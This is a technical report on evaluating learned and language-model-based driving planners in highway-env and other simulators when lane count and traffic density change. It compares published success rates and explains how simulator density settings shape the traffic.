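# Testing learned driving planners on unseen lane counts and traffic densities in simulation

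## Planners, simulated traffic and distribution shift

A planner is the part of an automated driving system that decides what the car does next. Other parts of the system turn camera, radar and lidar signals into a list of surrounding vehicles. The planner uses their positions and speeds to choose a manoeuvre, such as braking or moving one lane to the left, or a path for the car to follow. Engineers can write a planner by hand as a set of rules or have a computer learn one. Much of that learning happens in simulation, where crashes cause no injuries or damage.

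A learned planner that does well on the simulated road it was trained on may have learned something general about driving, or it may only fit that road's number of lanes and amount of traffic. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing the road. For example, they train the planner with four lanes, then test it with five lanes and denser traffic. Interpreting the result takes some knowledge of the simulator, which determines what the planner observes, what it can do and how the cars around it behave.

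### Inputs and actions

Researchers often run these tests in highway-env, an open-source simulator that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. It simulates a straight highway with several lanes. The planner under test controls one car, called the ego vehicle, and a few dozen other simulated cars make up the traffic.

No camera image is involved in the default set-up. The planner's input is a table with one row per vehicle, as the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page sets out. The ego vehicle has the top row. For every other car the table holds its position and speed relative to the ego vehicle, along the road and across it, plus a flag for whether the row describes a real car. Here is part of the page's worked example in metres and metres per second, with an empty row added:

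| Row | Present | Position along road | Position across road | Speed along road | Speed across road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Vehicle 1 | 1 | −15.0 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Vehicle 2 | 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vehicle 2 is 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, one lane (4 metres) over and 1.5 m/s slower. The number of rows is fixed, so zeros fill the unused rows when too few cars are nearby.

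By default, the Farama Foundation's source code gives the table five rows, so the planner gets data on at most four other cars, however crowded the road. It also leaves out traffic well behind the ego vehicle, so Vehicle 1 in the example would be missing and the planner changes lanes with little information about the cars behind it. The code also rescales every number to lie between −1 and 1. Unless the user fixes the scale, it divides the sideways position by the width of the whole road, so a one-lane offset becomes 0.25 on a four-lane road and 0.2 on a five-lane road.

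The planner outputs one of the five actions listed on the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page: faster, slower, keep speed, lane left and lane right. An action can only change the ego vehicle's target speed or target lane, and a simple controller inside the simulator handles steering and throttle. If the planner selects an unavailable action, such as a move left from the leftmost lane, the car keeps its speed. The planner therefore has to decide when to brake and when to change lanes, by default once per second, but doesn't have to keep the car within its lane.

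### Kinds of learned planner

In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by trial and error. The simulator returns a reward after every decision, and the training algorithm adjusts the planner to increase the total reward. The default reward in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* documentation is −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 m/s, the full amount at 30 m/s) and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lanes.

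*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) explains the widely used DQN (deep Q-network) algorithm and its main alternatives. In DQN, a neural network estimates the total future reward for each action, and the planner takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the algorithm moves each estimate towards r + γ·Q, where r is the reward just received, Q is the best estimate in the next situation, and γ is a discount factor, usually below 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. The sample script in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* guide sets γ to 0.8, so a crash five decisions away weighs about a third as much as an immediate one. The script trains for 20,000 decisions, which takes about 25 minutes on a laptop. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another common algorithm, adjusts the probabilities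 of the actions directly and limits how far one update can move them.

An imitation planner learns from recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the training algorithm gives the network the scene and adjusts its output towards what the human did next. This requires no reward or simulator, but the training data covers only the lane counts and traffic found on the recorded roads.

The newest kind of planner uses a large language model. The example that recurs most in this report is *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a highway-env scene in text, giving the positions, speeds and accelerations of the ego vehicle and the important cars around it. It then searches a store of earlier scenes for similar ones and adds them to the prompt, each with a worked-out decision. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasons step by step and ends with the number of an action. After a drive without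 incident, DiLu adds a few decisions from that drive to the store. After a crash, the stronger GPT-4 looks for the bad decision and writes a corrected one, which DiLu also stores.

Training DiLu leaves its language model unchanged and only adds to its store of examples, which grows from 5 written by people to 40. With an empty store, the median drive ended in a collision in under five seconds. It is harder to establish what DiLu has practised on than it is for a network trained from scratch, because the language model also draws on whatever its general training text contained about driving. DiLu takes 5 to 10 seconds per decision, which is too slow for a car on a motorway, though a simulator can pause while it decides.

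### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next. If it brakes, the car behind has to slow down, and the next input table contains the new gap. The drives in DiLu are closed-loop. Each consists of 30 decisions, one per second, and succeeds if the ego vehicle completes them all without a collision.

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and produces a decision or a path, and the evaluator measures how far this is from what the recorded driver did. The planner's output does not affect the next scene, which also comes from the recording.

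Suppose a planner in a line of traffic always drives 1 m/s faster than the human in the recording. In an open-loop test, this appears as a small, constant error of 1 m/s in every frame. In a closed-loop test, the gap ahead shrinks by 10 metres every ten seconds until the planner brakes or hits the car in front. Open-loop scores can also be too harsh, because a planner that overtakes where the human waited scores badly even if overtaking was safe. Closed-loop testing is also more practical for changes of lane count and density, because nobody has to find a recording of a five-lane road. But the other cars must react to the ego vehicle, and somebody has to decide how.

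### How the simulated traffic moves

In highway-env, as in many simulators, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. It is a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car ahead, and Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways:

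acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/d)²]

D = d₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, d is its distance to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster it is going than that car. D is the distance the driver wants. The remaining symbols are settings that describe the driver. The table compares highway-env's values for these settings, from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, with those of the "normal" car driver in Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), *Agents for Traffic Simulation*.

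| Symbol | Meaning | highway-env | Kesting and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver wants on an empty road | varies by car | 120 km/h |
| T | time gap the driver wants to the car ahead | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| d₀ | distance kept at a standstill | 10 m, including a 5 m car | 2 m, bumper to bumper |
| a | maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
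| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 | 4 |

The v/v₀ term reduces the car's acceleration as it nears its desired speed. The D/d term makes the car brake when the gap ahead is shorter than desired, and because this term is squared, the braking grows quickly as the gap closes.

Take a highway-env car doing 25 m/s that wants to do 30 m/s and comes up behind a car doing 20 m/s. The distance it would like is D = 10 + 1.5 × 25 + (25 × 5)/(2 × √15), which is about 64 metres. If the real distance is 50 metres, the acceleration is 3 × [1 − 0.48 − 1.62], or roughly −3.3 m/s², which is firm braking. At 100 metres the same sum gives +0.3 m/s², and the car is still gently speeding up. Traffic density, the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, enters through d: more cars means shorter gaps, and everyone slows down. (The setting that highway-env calls density is a different quantity.)

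A lane-change rule such as MOBIL lets a car change lanes only if the car that would end up behind it would not have to brake harder than a fixed limit, which is 2 m/s² in highway-env. The change must also bring the car a minimum gain in acceleration, and a "politeness" weight sets how much its neighbours' gains and losses count.

Highway-env sets politeness to zero, so a simulated car's incentive to change lanes depends only on its own gain. The lane-change rule uses the IDM formula to predict how the car behind would brake, but if that car is the ego vehicle, the planner may not brake that way. As Treiber and colleagues stress, cars that all follow one another under IDM do not collide, so a crash that ends a test drive nearly always involves the ego vehicle.

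### Distribution shift

A starting situation x consists of the number of lanes and the positions and speeds of the other cars. In training, x follows a probability distribution p, and in the test it follows a distribution q. Distribution shift means that p and q differ. The planner's score on a drive that starts from x is S(x), for example 1 for no collision and 0 for a collision. Training optimizes the average of S under p, while the test measures the average of S under q, and a high value of one does not guarantee a high value of the other.

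The definition uses starting situations because, in closed loop, later situations also depend on the planner. A cautious planner and an aggressive one soon encounter different traffic on the same road.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a standard framework for testing on unseen conditions. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a "context" that the environment draws at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the end, with separate sets of contexts for training and testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "zero-shot policy transfer" for the problem of scoring well on the test contexts after learning only on the training ones. "Zero-shot" means the planner gets no period of adjustment in between. In driving tests, the context is the configuration, meaning one setting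 of lane count and traffic density.

Many driving tests are a severe case of distribution shift, because the training distribution p contains only one configuration. A planner that has driven only on four-lane roads has had no chance to learn that the number of lanes can vary. Cars sometimes bunch up even in fairly light traffic, so training will have included some of the tight gaps found in a denser test, but a four-lane simulation never includes a five-lane road.

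Lane count and traffic density are popular things to vary because they are easy to change. They are two numbers in highway-env's settings, 4 and 1 by default, and the example in the *Getting Started* guide changes the lane count in a single line. The traffic formula, the five actions, the reward and the definition of success can all stay the same, so a drop in score has few possible causes. Isolating these variables on real roads is close to impossible, because a five-lane motorway is likely to differ from a four-lane one in its speeds, junctions, lorries and drivers' habits, and an experimenter can't hold those constant. Even in the simulator the isolation is imperfect. Sideways positions are rescaled automatically, so changing the lane count also changes the meaning of the planner's input numbers unless the experimenter fixes the scale.

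To test a planner, researchers train it on one configuration and then freeze it. For a neural network, freezing means no further learning, and for a planner like DiLu it means no new entries in the store. They then run the planner on the training configuration with fresh traffic and on configurations it was not trained on, keeping the length of drive and the definition of success the same, and compare the scores. Wen and colleagues trained DiLu and a reinforcement-learning planner called GRAD on four lanes at a density setting of 2.0, then tested both on that configuration and on five lanes at 2.5 and 3.0. Both planners did worse on five lanes.

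## The test with four training lanes and five test lanes

Since 2023, several research groups have copied the comparison between DiLu and GRAD, training on four lanes and testing on five lanes with denser traffic. They measure the success rate, the share of test drives that succeed, in each configuration. The generalisation gap is the success rate in the training configuration minus the rate in an unseen one.

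Scores from different groups vary too much to be treated as results of a single experiment, though the groups often print one another's scores side by side. GRAD's success rate on the four-lane road, for example, is 31%, 69% or 94%, depending on which group tested it.

### How the test began

GRAD predates the test. Xi and Sukthankar presented it at a workshop in 2022, in *A Graph Representation for Autonomous Driving*, as a better way to describe traffic to a planner. In a table of vehicles like highway-env's, swapping two rows changes the network's input but not the scene. GRAD instead uses a graph, where the order of the vehicles doesn't matter, and adds an estimate of where each car will go next. They trained and tested GRAD on a crowded six-lane highway, so their results don't cover a change in the number of lanes.

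The change in lane count came with DiLu, which appeared in 2023 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Wen and colleagues retrained GRAD for 600,000 decisions, thirty times as many as in highway-env's sample script. (The main text of their paper gives 600,000 episodes, but the appendix gives 600,000 action steps, or about 20,000 drives of 30 decisions each.) DiLu and GRAD then drove in ten scenarios on each of the three configurations, from four lanes at density 2 to five lanes at density 3.

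DiLu succeeded in 70, 65 and 35% of its drives across the three configurations. GRAD succeeded in 69% on the first but only about 10% on the hardest, a relative drop of 85%. In many of its failures, GRAD braked too late and hit the car ahead. Wen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning tends to overfit the training environment, while DiLu's experience carries over to new ones.

DiLu's result depends heavily on how many stored examples go into each prompt. In a smaller experiment with 20 stored examples, Wen and colleagues found that with three examples in each prompt, the median drive lasted 13 decisions on the four-lane road and 5 on the hardest five-lane road. With five examples in each prompt, the medians were 30 (a complete drive) and 23.

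These scores are out of date, although the test's design has outlasted the planners. DiLu used GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old, so its 35% is no guide to what a current model could do on the same road.

### Later versions

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, kept the three configurations and used them to compare rewards. Their starting point was that good driving is hard to describe, because a car can be safe in countless ways, whereas a crash is easy to describe. At each decision during training, a pretrained model turns the current scene into a list of numbers and does the same with the sentence "a collision is happening". The reward is then

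reward = 1 − similarity(scene, sentence)

where similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The less the scene resembles a collision, the higher the reward. Ye and colleagues built three versions, in which the pretrained model receives an image of the scene, a short video, or a text listing the collisions that would happen within seconds. They trained all three planners with PPO, along with GRAD and a simple baseline that earns a constant reward for every step it survives. The pretrained model plays no part once training ends.

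The test used 17 scenario seeds from DiLu's published code. On the four-lane road, all three LORD planners completed all 17 drives, and GRAD completed 16. On five lanes at density 3, the video version completed 14 drives, the image version 11, and the text version and GRAD 10 each. The video version's results support Ye and colleagues' claim that LORD generalises better than the baselines, but the image and text versions completed at most one more drive than GRAD on either road.

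In the same study, Ye and colleagues replaced the sentence about a collision with one about driving safely, and rewarded the planner for resembling it. Both planners completed every drive on the four-lane road, so the four-lane score does not distinguish them. On five lanes at density 3, the success rate was 24% with the safe-driving sentence and 59% with the collision sentence.

Kou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PADriver*, tested their planner mainly on the four-lane road. The planner is a language model that also takes an overhead image of the road, and a line in the prompt sets it to drive slowly, normally or fast. It decides ten times per second. In 30 drives per mode, it succeeded 29 times in slow mode, 25 in normal and 17 in fast. DiLu succeeded 28 times under the same conditions.

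Kou and colleagues also tested PADriver on wider roads, changing the number of lanes and the density separately. Going from four lanes to five at density 2 increased the number of successes, which they suggest may be because the wider road was emptier. Successes fell slightly with six lanes at density 2 and sharply with six lanes at density 3. In DiLu's test, the lane count and density rise together, so its scores can't show which change lowered performance.

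*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same three configurations as DiLu. It describes the surroundings of the ego vehicle as a grid of five rows and three columns, one column per lane, with a danger level from 0 to 3 in each cell. It stores grids together with actions that proved right, as well as partial rules, for example that danger in front calls for a lane change. In dangerous situations, an exact match in the store determines the action. Otherwise, a language model chooses within limits set by the rules. After storing 16 entries from six crashes, RESPOND succeeded in 100, 80 and 70% of its drives in the three configurations.

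Chen and colleagues also ran RESPOND with an empty store, and it scored 70, 55 and 35% from the easiest configuration to the hardest. It had no stored experience of four-lane roads to overfit to, so this drop suggests that much of the fall in such tests comes from the harder traffic itself, although RESPOND's rules and thresholds may have been tuned on the four-lane road.

The study's comparison of learning speed is less well supported. Chen and colleagues say DiLu needs about 40 collisions, and conclude that RESPOND learns roughly seven times as efficiently. The number 40 matches the size of DiLu's store, but that store includes examples that people wrote and decisions from drives without a collision.

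The most recent version is in *C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the planner queries a language model five times about how the nearby cars are placed and what to do. It computes a trust score from how well the answers agree and whether the suggested action is physically plausible. A search then simulates 50 possible continuations, and the trust score determines how much the language model's suggestions influence the search. C-TRAIL keeps adjusting its trust scores during the test drive, so it isn't frozen as completely as GRAD.

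Cui and colleagues kept the seen highway at four lanes and density 2 but changed the unseen one to four or five lanes at density 3, so some unseen roads differ from the training road only in density. They also added merging, roundabout and intersection scenarios and two sets of recorded traffic, for six scenarios in all. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals.

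C-TRAIL's highway success rate fell from 88.3% to 86.8%, a drop much smaller than the ±6.0-point interval around the second figure. Averaged over the six scenarios, C-TRAIL lost 1.7 points, GRAD 7.3 and DiLu 8.4. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 lowered C-TRAIL's highway success rates only slightly, to 86.6% and 83.8%.

DiLu's highway success rate fell by 14.8 points when 30% of the simulated cars cut in suddenly at close range, compared with 9.1 points when the number of lanes and the traffic density changed.

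The table gives the highway results as percentages. A dash means the study did not test that configuration. GRAD's 47% is the figure Chen and colleagues report for DiLu's version of the test.

| Study | Planner | Test drives per configuration | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | DiLu | 10 scenarios | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| Wen and colleagues | GRAD | 10 scenarios | 69 | 47 | 10 |
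| Ye and colleagues | GRAD | 17 | 94 | 88 | 59 |
| Ye and colleagues | constant reward | 17 | 100 | 88 | 53 |
| Ye and colleagues | LORD, image | 17 | 100 | 88 | 65 |
| Ye and colleagues | LORD, video | 17 | 100 | 88 | 82 |
| Ye and colleagues | LORD, text | 17 | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| Kou and colleagues | DiLu | 30 | 93 | – | – |
| Kou and colleagues | PADriver, slow | 30 | 97 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | RESPOND | not stated | 100 | 80 | 70 |
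| Chen and colleagues | RESPOND, empty store | not stated | 70 | 55 | 35 |
| Cui and colleagues | GRAD | 5 seeds | 31 | – | about 7 points lower (average of six scenarios) |
| Cui and colleagues | DiLu | 5 seeds | 73 | – | 64 (4 or 5 lanes) |
| Cui and colleagues | C-TRAIL | 5 seeds | 88 | – | 87 (4 or 5 lanes) |

### Different scores for the same planner

The disagreement over GRAD matters because DiLu's main conclusion depends on GRAD's large drop in score. In the runs by Wen and colleagues, GRAD lost 59 points between the easiest configuration and the hardest, and DiLu lost 35. In the runs by Ye and colleagues, GRAD also lost 35 points, but that was 38% of its starting score, while DiLu's loss was 50% of its own. On those numbers, GRAD, the reinforcement-learning planner, generalises at least as well as DiLu, which uses a language model.

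Later papers have reused the older scores. LORD, by Ye and colleagues, lists DiLu at 70.00, 65.00 and 35.00%, which 17 drives can't produce, and gives no driving distances for it. Ye and colleagues evidently copied the row from the DiLu paper. RESPOND's comparison uses the same three figures for DiLu and the low scores for GRAD, although LORD had appeared the year before. On the hardest configuration, RESPOND leads GRAD by 60 points if GRAD is given the 10% that Chen and colleagues print, but it would lead by 11 if GRAD were given the 59% that Ye and colleagues measured.

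More frequent decisions are the obvious candidate to explain DiLu's jump from 70% to 93% on the four-lane road. Wen and colleagues let the planner decide once per second, while Kou and colleagues let it decide ten times per second. A car closing on the one ahead at 5 m/s gets 5 metres closer between decisions at the slower rate and half a metre closer at the faster one, so a planner that decides more often can correct a bad choice before it causes a crash. Chen and colleagues also point to the faster rate when they compare PADriver's scores with their own.

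However, Kou and colleagues also changed the scenarios, and their DiLu drove very cautiously, averaging 46 km/h. The higher decision rate also makes testing slow. DiLu took 24 seconds per decision on their equipment, so simulating a 30-second drive with 300 decisions would take about two hours.

GRAD's scores are harder to explain, because the two groups that ran it on DiLu's three configurations differed in several ways. Both groups gave GRAD data on up to 32 surrounding cars, so that doesn't explain the difference in scores. The speed range is also an unlikely cause. Wen and colleagues let GRAD choose target speeds from 10 to 32 m/s, and Ye and colleagues from 20 to 40 m/s. The faster version, from Ye and colleagues, covered 930 metres in a 30-second drive on the four-lane road, an average of about 31 m/s, and still crashed less often.

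The length of the training drives is a more promising explanation. In both versions GRAD earned 0.2 for each step it survived and up to 0.8 more for speed, with no penalty for a collision. A crash therefore lost GRAD only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the drive. Ye and colleagues trained on 60-second drives, in which a crash after 20 seconds forfeited 40 seconds of reward. If Wen and colleagues trained on drives as short as their 30-second tests, the same crash forfeited only 10 seconds of reward, and GRAD had less incentive to avoid crashes. Nobody has tested this by varying the length of the training drives and holding everything else fixed.

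The planner's reward also affects the score. The constant-reward baseline earned nothing for speed and averaged about 20 m/s on the four-lane road, its lowest available target speed. It completed all 17 drives there, while GRAD completed 16. On five lanes at density 3, it crashed in 8 of 17 drives, while GRAD crashed in 7. Wen and colleagues note that traffic slows as density rises, and a car that can't choose a target below 20 m/s will hit slower cars unless it finds a gap in another lane. Part of the fall in these scores may therefore come from the available target speeds, regardless of what the planner learned.

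The groups also chose actions differently when running the trained planner. Wen and colleagues used a deterministic version of GRAD, which always makes the same choice in the same scene, while Ye and colleagues sampled actions at random from PPO's probabilities. Random sampling would normally add a few mistakes, so this difference probably doesn't explain the higher scores in LORD.

C-TRAIL's 31% for GRAD comes from a different measurement. C-TRAIL's drives last 10 decisions instead of 30, which should make them easier. A planner with a constant risk of crashing that survives 30 seconds 69% of the time would survive 10 seconds 88% of the time. But its success rate has a tolerance of 2 metres and appears beside two measures of how far the planned path strays from a reference path, so a drive can apparently fail without a collision.

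Training may also have differed. Cui and colleagues collected 100,000 decisions per scenario, and if GRAD learned from no more than that, it had a sixth of the training that Wen and colleagues gave it. Whatever the cause, GRAD's average drop of 7.3 points is not evidence that it generalises well, because it started at 31% and could not have lost 59 points.

DiLu scores 73% on the four-lane highway in C-TRAIL and 70% in its own paper, but these similar scores are not directly comparable because the two papers use drives of different lengths and define success differently.

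The three studies also used different sets of starting traffic, which makes their results harder to compare. Kou and colleagues used 30 consecutive seeds and kept the rest for generating training data. By their account, DiLu picks 10 seeds at random from a list its makers chose by hand. Ye and colleagues took 17 seeds from DiLu's code, which may be that same list. Hand-picked seeds can give easier or harder traffic than average, and a random choice of 10 can differ between runs.

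### Percentages that ten drives cannot produce

Ten drives that each end in success or failure can only give success rates in multiples of 10%. DiLu's 70% fits, but its 65% and 35% and GRAD's 69% and 47% do not, so the published scores must come from more than ten single drives.

For GRAD, the appendix to the DiLu paper offers a partial explanation. Wen and colleagues evaluated each trained model over 24 drives and drew GRAD's training curve from five independent runs. A single model's 24 drives can't produce 69%, because 16 successes make 67% and 17 make 71%. Five models would make 120 drives in total, and 83 successes out of 120 is 69%. This is weak evidence, since 120 drives can produce any whole percentage. If this explanation is right, GRAD's scores are averages over five training runs and many more drives than DiLu's.

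The appendix gives no such explanation for DiLu. Its scores of 70, 65 and 35% exactly match 14, 13 and 7 successes in 20 drives per configuration. Each of the ten scenarios could have run twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The list of 17 seeds fits less well. With 17 drives, 11 and 6 successes round to 65 and 35%, but 12 successes round to 71%, not 70%.

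RESPOND's scores raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues followed DiLu's protocol, yet their results include 85, 75 and 55%, which are possible with twenty drives but not with ten. With twenty drives, each crash lowers the score by five percentage points, so DiLu's drop from 70 to 65% on the first five-lane road is one extra crash.

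## How simulators set lane count and traffic density

DiLu's test raises highway-env's density setting by 50%, from 2 to 3, but this increases the number of cars per kilometre of lane by only 36%. The simulator divides by the setting when it spaces out the cars at the start of a drive, and it also uses the lane count in that calculation.

### How highway-env lays out the traffic

The lane setting fixes how many parallel lanes the simulator builds. By default, highway-env then puts the ego vehicle in a random lane at 25 m/s and adds 50 other cars, one at a time. Each new car gets a random lane and a random speed between 70 and 80% of the 30 m/s speed limit, so 21 to 24 m/s. In highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, the new car goes ahead of the foremost car already on the road, whichever lane that car is in, at a distance in metres of

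spacing = (1 / density setting) × (12 + speed) × e^(−lanes/8)

The code then varies this distance at random by up to 10% either way. The calculation puts each new car in front of the last one, although a comment in the code describes it as going behind. The last factor is 0.6065 for four lanes and 0.5353 for five, so successive cars sit closer together on a road with more lanes, where they are less likely to share a lane.

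The average speed is 22.5 m/s, so 12 + speed averages 34.5. For DiLu's three configurations, that gives:

| Configuration | Average spacing between successive cars | Vehicles per km of road | Vehicles per lane-km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 34.5 × 0.6065 / 2 = 10.46 m | 1000 / 10.46 = 95.6 | 95.6 / 4 = 23.9 |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 34.5 × 0.5353 / 2.5 = 7.387 m | 1000 / 7.387 = 135.4 | 135.4 / 5 = 27.1 |
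| 5 lanes, density 3 | 34.5 × 0.5353 / 3 = 6.156 m | 1000 / 6.156 = 162.4 | 162.4 / 5 = 32.5 |

Cars in the same lane are on average 42 metres apart in the easiest configuration and 31 metres apart in the hardest. At 22.5 m/s, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.4 seconds.

Adding a lane without changing the density setting makes each lane emptier. At a setting of 2, going from four lanes to five raises the number of cars per kilometre of road from 96 to 108 but lowers the number per lane-kilometre from 23.9 to 21.7. A sixth lane lowers it to 20.5. These figures fit Kou and colleagues' suggestion that PADriver did better on five lanes than on four because the wider road was emptier. They don't explain why PADriver did slightly worse on six lanes, which were emptier still.

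At the same density setting, roads with fewer lanes have more cars per lane. The default density setting of 1 gives about 12 cars per lane-kilometre on four lanes, 14 on three lanes and 33 on a single lane. A one-lane road at this setting is as crowded, per lane, as DiLu's hardest configuration.

The formula also breaks down when the road is crowded. Six lanes at density 3, the configuration where PADriver's successes fell sharply, has an average spacing of 5.4 metres, and the cars are 5 metres long. Random variation puts some successive cars less than 5 metres apart, and they overlap if they are in the same lane. By this arithmetic, about 2% of successive pairs overlap, or roughly one pair per drive with 50 cars. The standard version of the simulator treats an overlap as a crash and stops both cars, which leaves a wreck ahead of the ego vehicle. If Kou and colleagues used the standard layout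 code, some of PADriver's failures on that road may be due to wrecks that were there from the start.

### What happens after the start

Highway-env places each car ahead of the previous one, so the ego vehicle starts behind all the others. The 50 cars form a column about 520 metres long on four lanes at density 2 and about 310 metres on five lanes at density 3. Highway-env adds no cars during the drive, so the density setting describes only the traffic at the start.

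That first moment can be dangerous. On five lanes at density 3, the nearest car is about 6 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, measured centre to centre, and in one drive out of five it is in the same lane. The ego vehicle then starts about a metre behind that car's bumper and is moving faster, so it will probably crash within a second or so unless the planner's first decision is to slow down. Three or four of 17 randomly chosen seeds would begin like this, so it matters whether somebody picked the seeds by hand.

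Traffic thins out after the start. The IDM settings in highway-env give a car travelling at 22.5 m/s a desired distance of at least 10 + 1.5 × 22.5 ≈ 44 metres to the car ahead. The average spacing in all three of DiLu's configurations is smaller than that, so the cars brake and spread out. A spacing of 44 metres corresponds to 23 cars per kilometre of lane. If the cars at the front hold their starting speed, the density in all three configurations drifts towards that figure or below it, and much of the difference between "density 2" and "density 3" is temporary.

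As the traffic stretches out, the cars at the back slow down, and the ego vehicle meets these cars first. In the hardest configuration, each lane has about ten cars and nine gaps, and each gap is about 13 metres too short, so the last car has to drop back nearly 120 metres relative to the first. If this took the whole 30 seconds of a drive, the last car would average about 4 m/s less than the first, or 18 to 19 m/s. That is below 20 m/s, the lowest target speed in the runs by Ye and colleagues, which may help explain why their constant-reward baseline crashed so often on this road. These are estimates from the code, and counting cars and logging speeds during test drives would give better evidence.

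A planner that can drive slower than the traffic can instead fall behind it. In the PADriver study, DiLu averaged 46 km/h, or about 13 m/s. If the traffic ahead was moving at 22 m/s, it would have pulled away by about 270 metres over 30 seconds. Under the standard layout, no car starts behind the ego vehicle, so none could have hit it from behind. DiLu's 93% success rate in that study may therefore partly reflect driving on an almost empty road.

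Fast planners also leave some of the traffic behind. In the runs by Ye and colleagues, GRAD averaged about 31 m/s on the four-lane road, which was fast enough to gain about 250 metres on cars travelling at 22.5 m/s and pass half of the column. Planners tested at the same density setting can therefore face very different amounts of traffic, depending on their speed.

### Density in other simulators

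Even papers that use highway-env define "density" differently. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a modified version with a 520-metre road and defines three density levels by the number of cars. Level 3 has 4 to 6 cars controlled by the learning algorithm and 4 to 6 driven by simulated humans. That is 15 to 23 cars per kilometre of road, compared with about 162 at DiLu's density 3.

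*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. Each block has its own number of lanes, and a fork can change that number partway along the road. PGDrive's density setting has a physical unit, vehicles per lane per 10 metres, so a setting of 0.1 means 10 cars per lane-kilometre. The simulator calculates the number of cars by multiplying the setting by the length of the road network, in units of 10 metres, and by its average number of lanes. A three-lane road 500 metres long at 0.1 gets 0.1 × 500 × 3 / 10 = 15 cars. On this scale, DiLu's configurations would range from 0.24 to 0.33.

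MetaDrive, a later simulator from largely the same group, has a default density of 0.1. MetaDrive's *Environments* guide warns that the setting has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles. In its example of ten maps, the average was 8.0 cars at 0.1 and 43.4 at 0.5, so five times the setting gave 5.4 times the cars. The traffic that the planner meets also depends on the traffic mode. In the default "trigger" mode, cars stand still until the ego vehicle comes near, and they disappear after reaching their destinations. In "respawn" mode, they all move from the start and reappear at a spawn point after arriving, which keeps the traffic from thinning out as it does in highway-env. The lane count can vary from map to map, and every map in the guide's example has two or three lanes. That example also varies lane width, so an experimenter has to switch that off to isolate the effect of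 lane count.

SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, can add cars at the start of the road throughout the simulation, at an interval the user sets. A reply on Eclipse's SUMO mailing list, *SUMO traffic model generation*, explains that the spacing between cars is this interval multiplied by their speed. One car every 8 seconds at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) gives a spacing of 111 metres, or a density of 9 cars per kilometre. The spacing stays constant only if the user also turns off SUMO's random variation in speed.

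*Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) reports both the probability of a new car entering each second and the resulting traffic density. On a road with a merging lane, a probability of 0.56 gave about 16 vehicles per kilometre. On a two-lane freeway, a probability of 0.14 gave about 11. The probability was four times as high on the merging road, but the density was less than 50% higher.

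The numbers are still hard to reconcile. The rate divided by the density implies an average speed of 35 m/s on the merging road and 13 m/s on the freeway, but the table of driver settings lists a default top speed of 8.33 m/s. At that speed, the merging road would hold 67 cars per kilometre if every car managed to enter. Anyone reproducing this traffic would have to guess which number to match.

Lin and colleagues then raised the probability without retraining their planners. On the freeway, raising it from 0.14 to 0.20 cut the success rate of a planner trained in uniform traffic from 98.9% to 66.5%, over 1,000 test drives per setting. On the merging road, a larger proportional increase, from 0.56 to 0.89, lowered such a planner's success rate by only four percentage points. The percentage increase in an insertion setting is therefore a poor guide to how much harder the road becomes.

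In CARLA, a simulator with realistic camera images, the user sets the number of vehicles for a whole town. The same number makes traffic denser in a small town than in a large one, and the cars may gather on a few streets. The user can't easily change the lane count, because each road's lanes are part of the town. Li and colleagues, the PGDrive group, count only about ten towns, all made by hand and hard to modify. Testing on more lanes therefore usually means testing on another road, where the curves and junctions also differ.

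Of these simulators, SLEDGE has the most realistic road layouts but the least direct control over them. In *SLEDGE*, Chitta, Dauner and Geiger trained a generative model on recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The model can add new traffic to a real map or generate both the lanes and the traffic. SLEDGE has no setting for lane count, so the number of lanes depends on what the model generates. For "hard" traffic, the simulator generates eight versions of a scene and keeps the one with the most road users.

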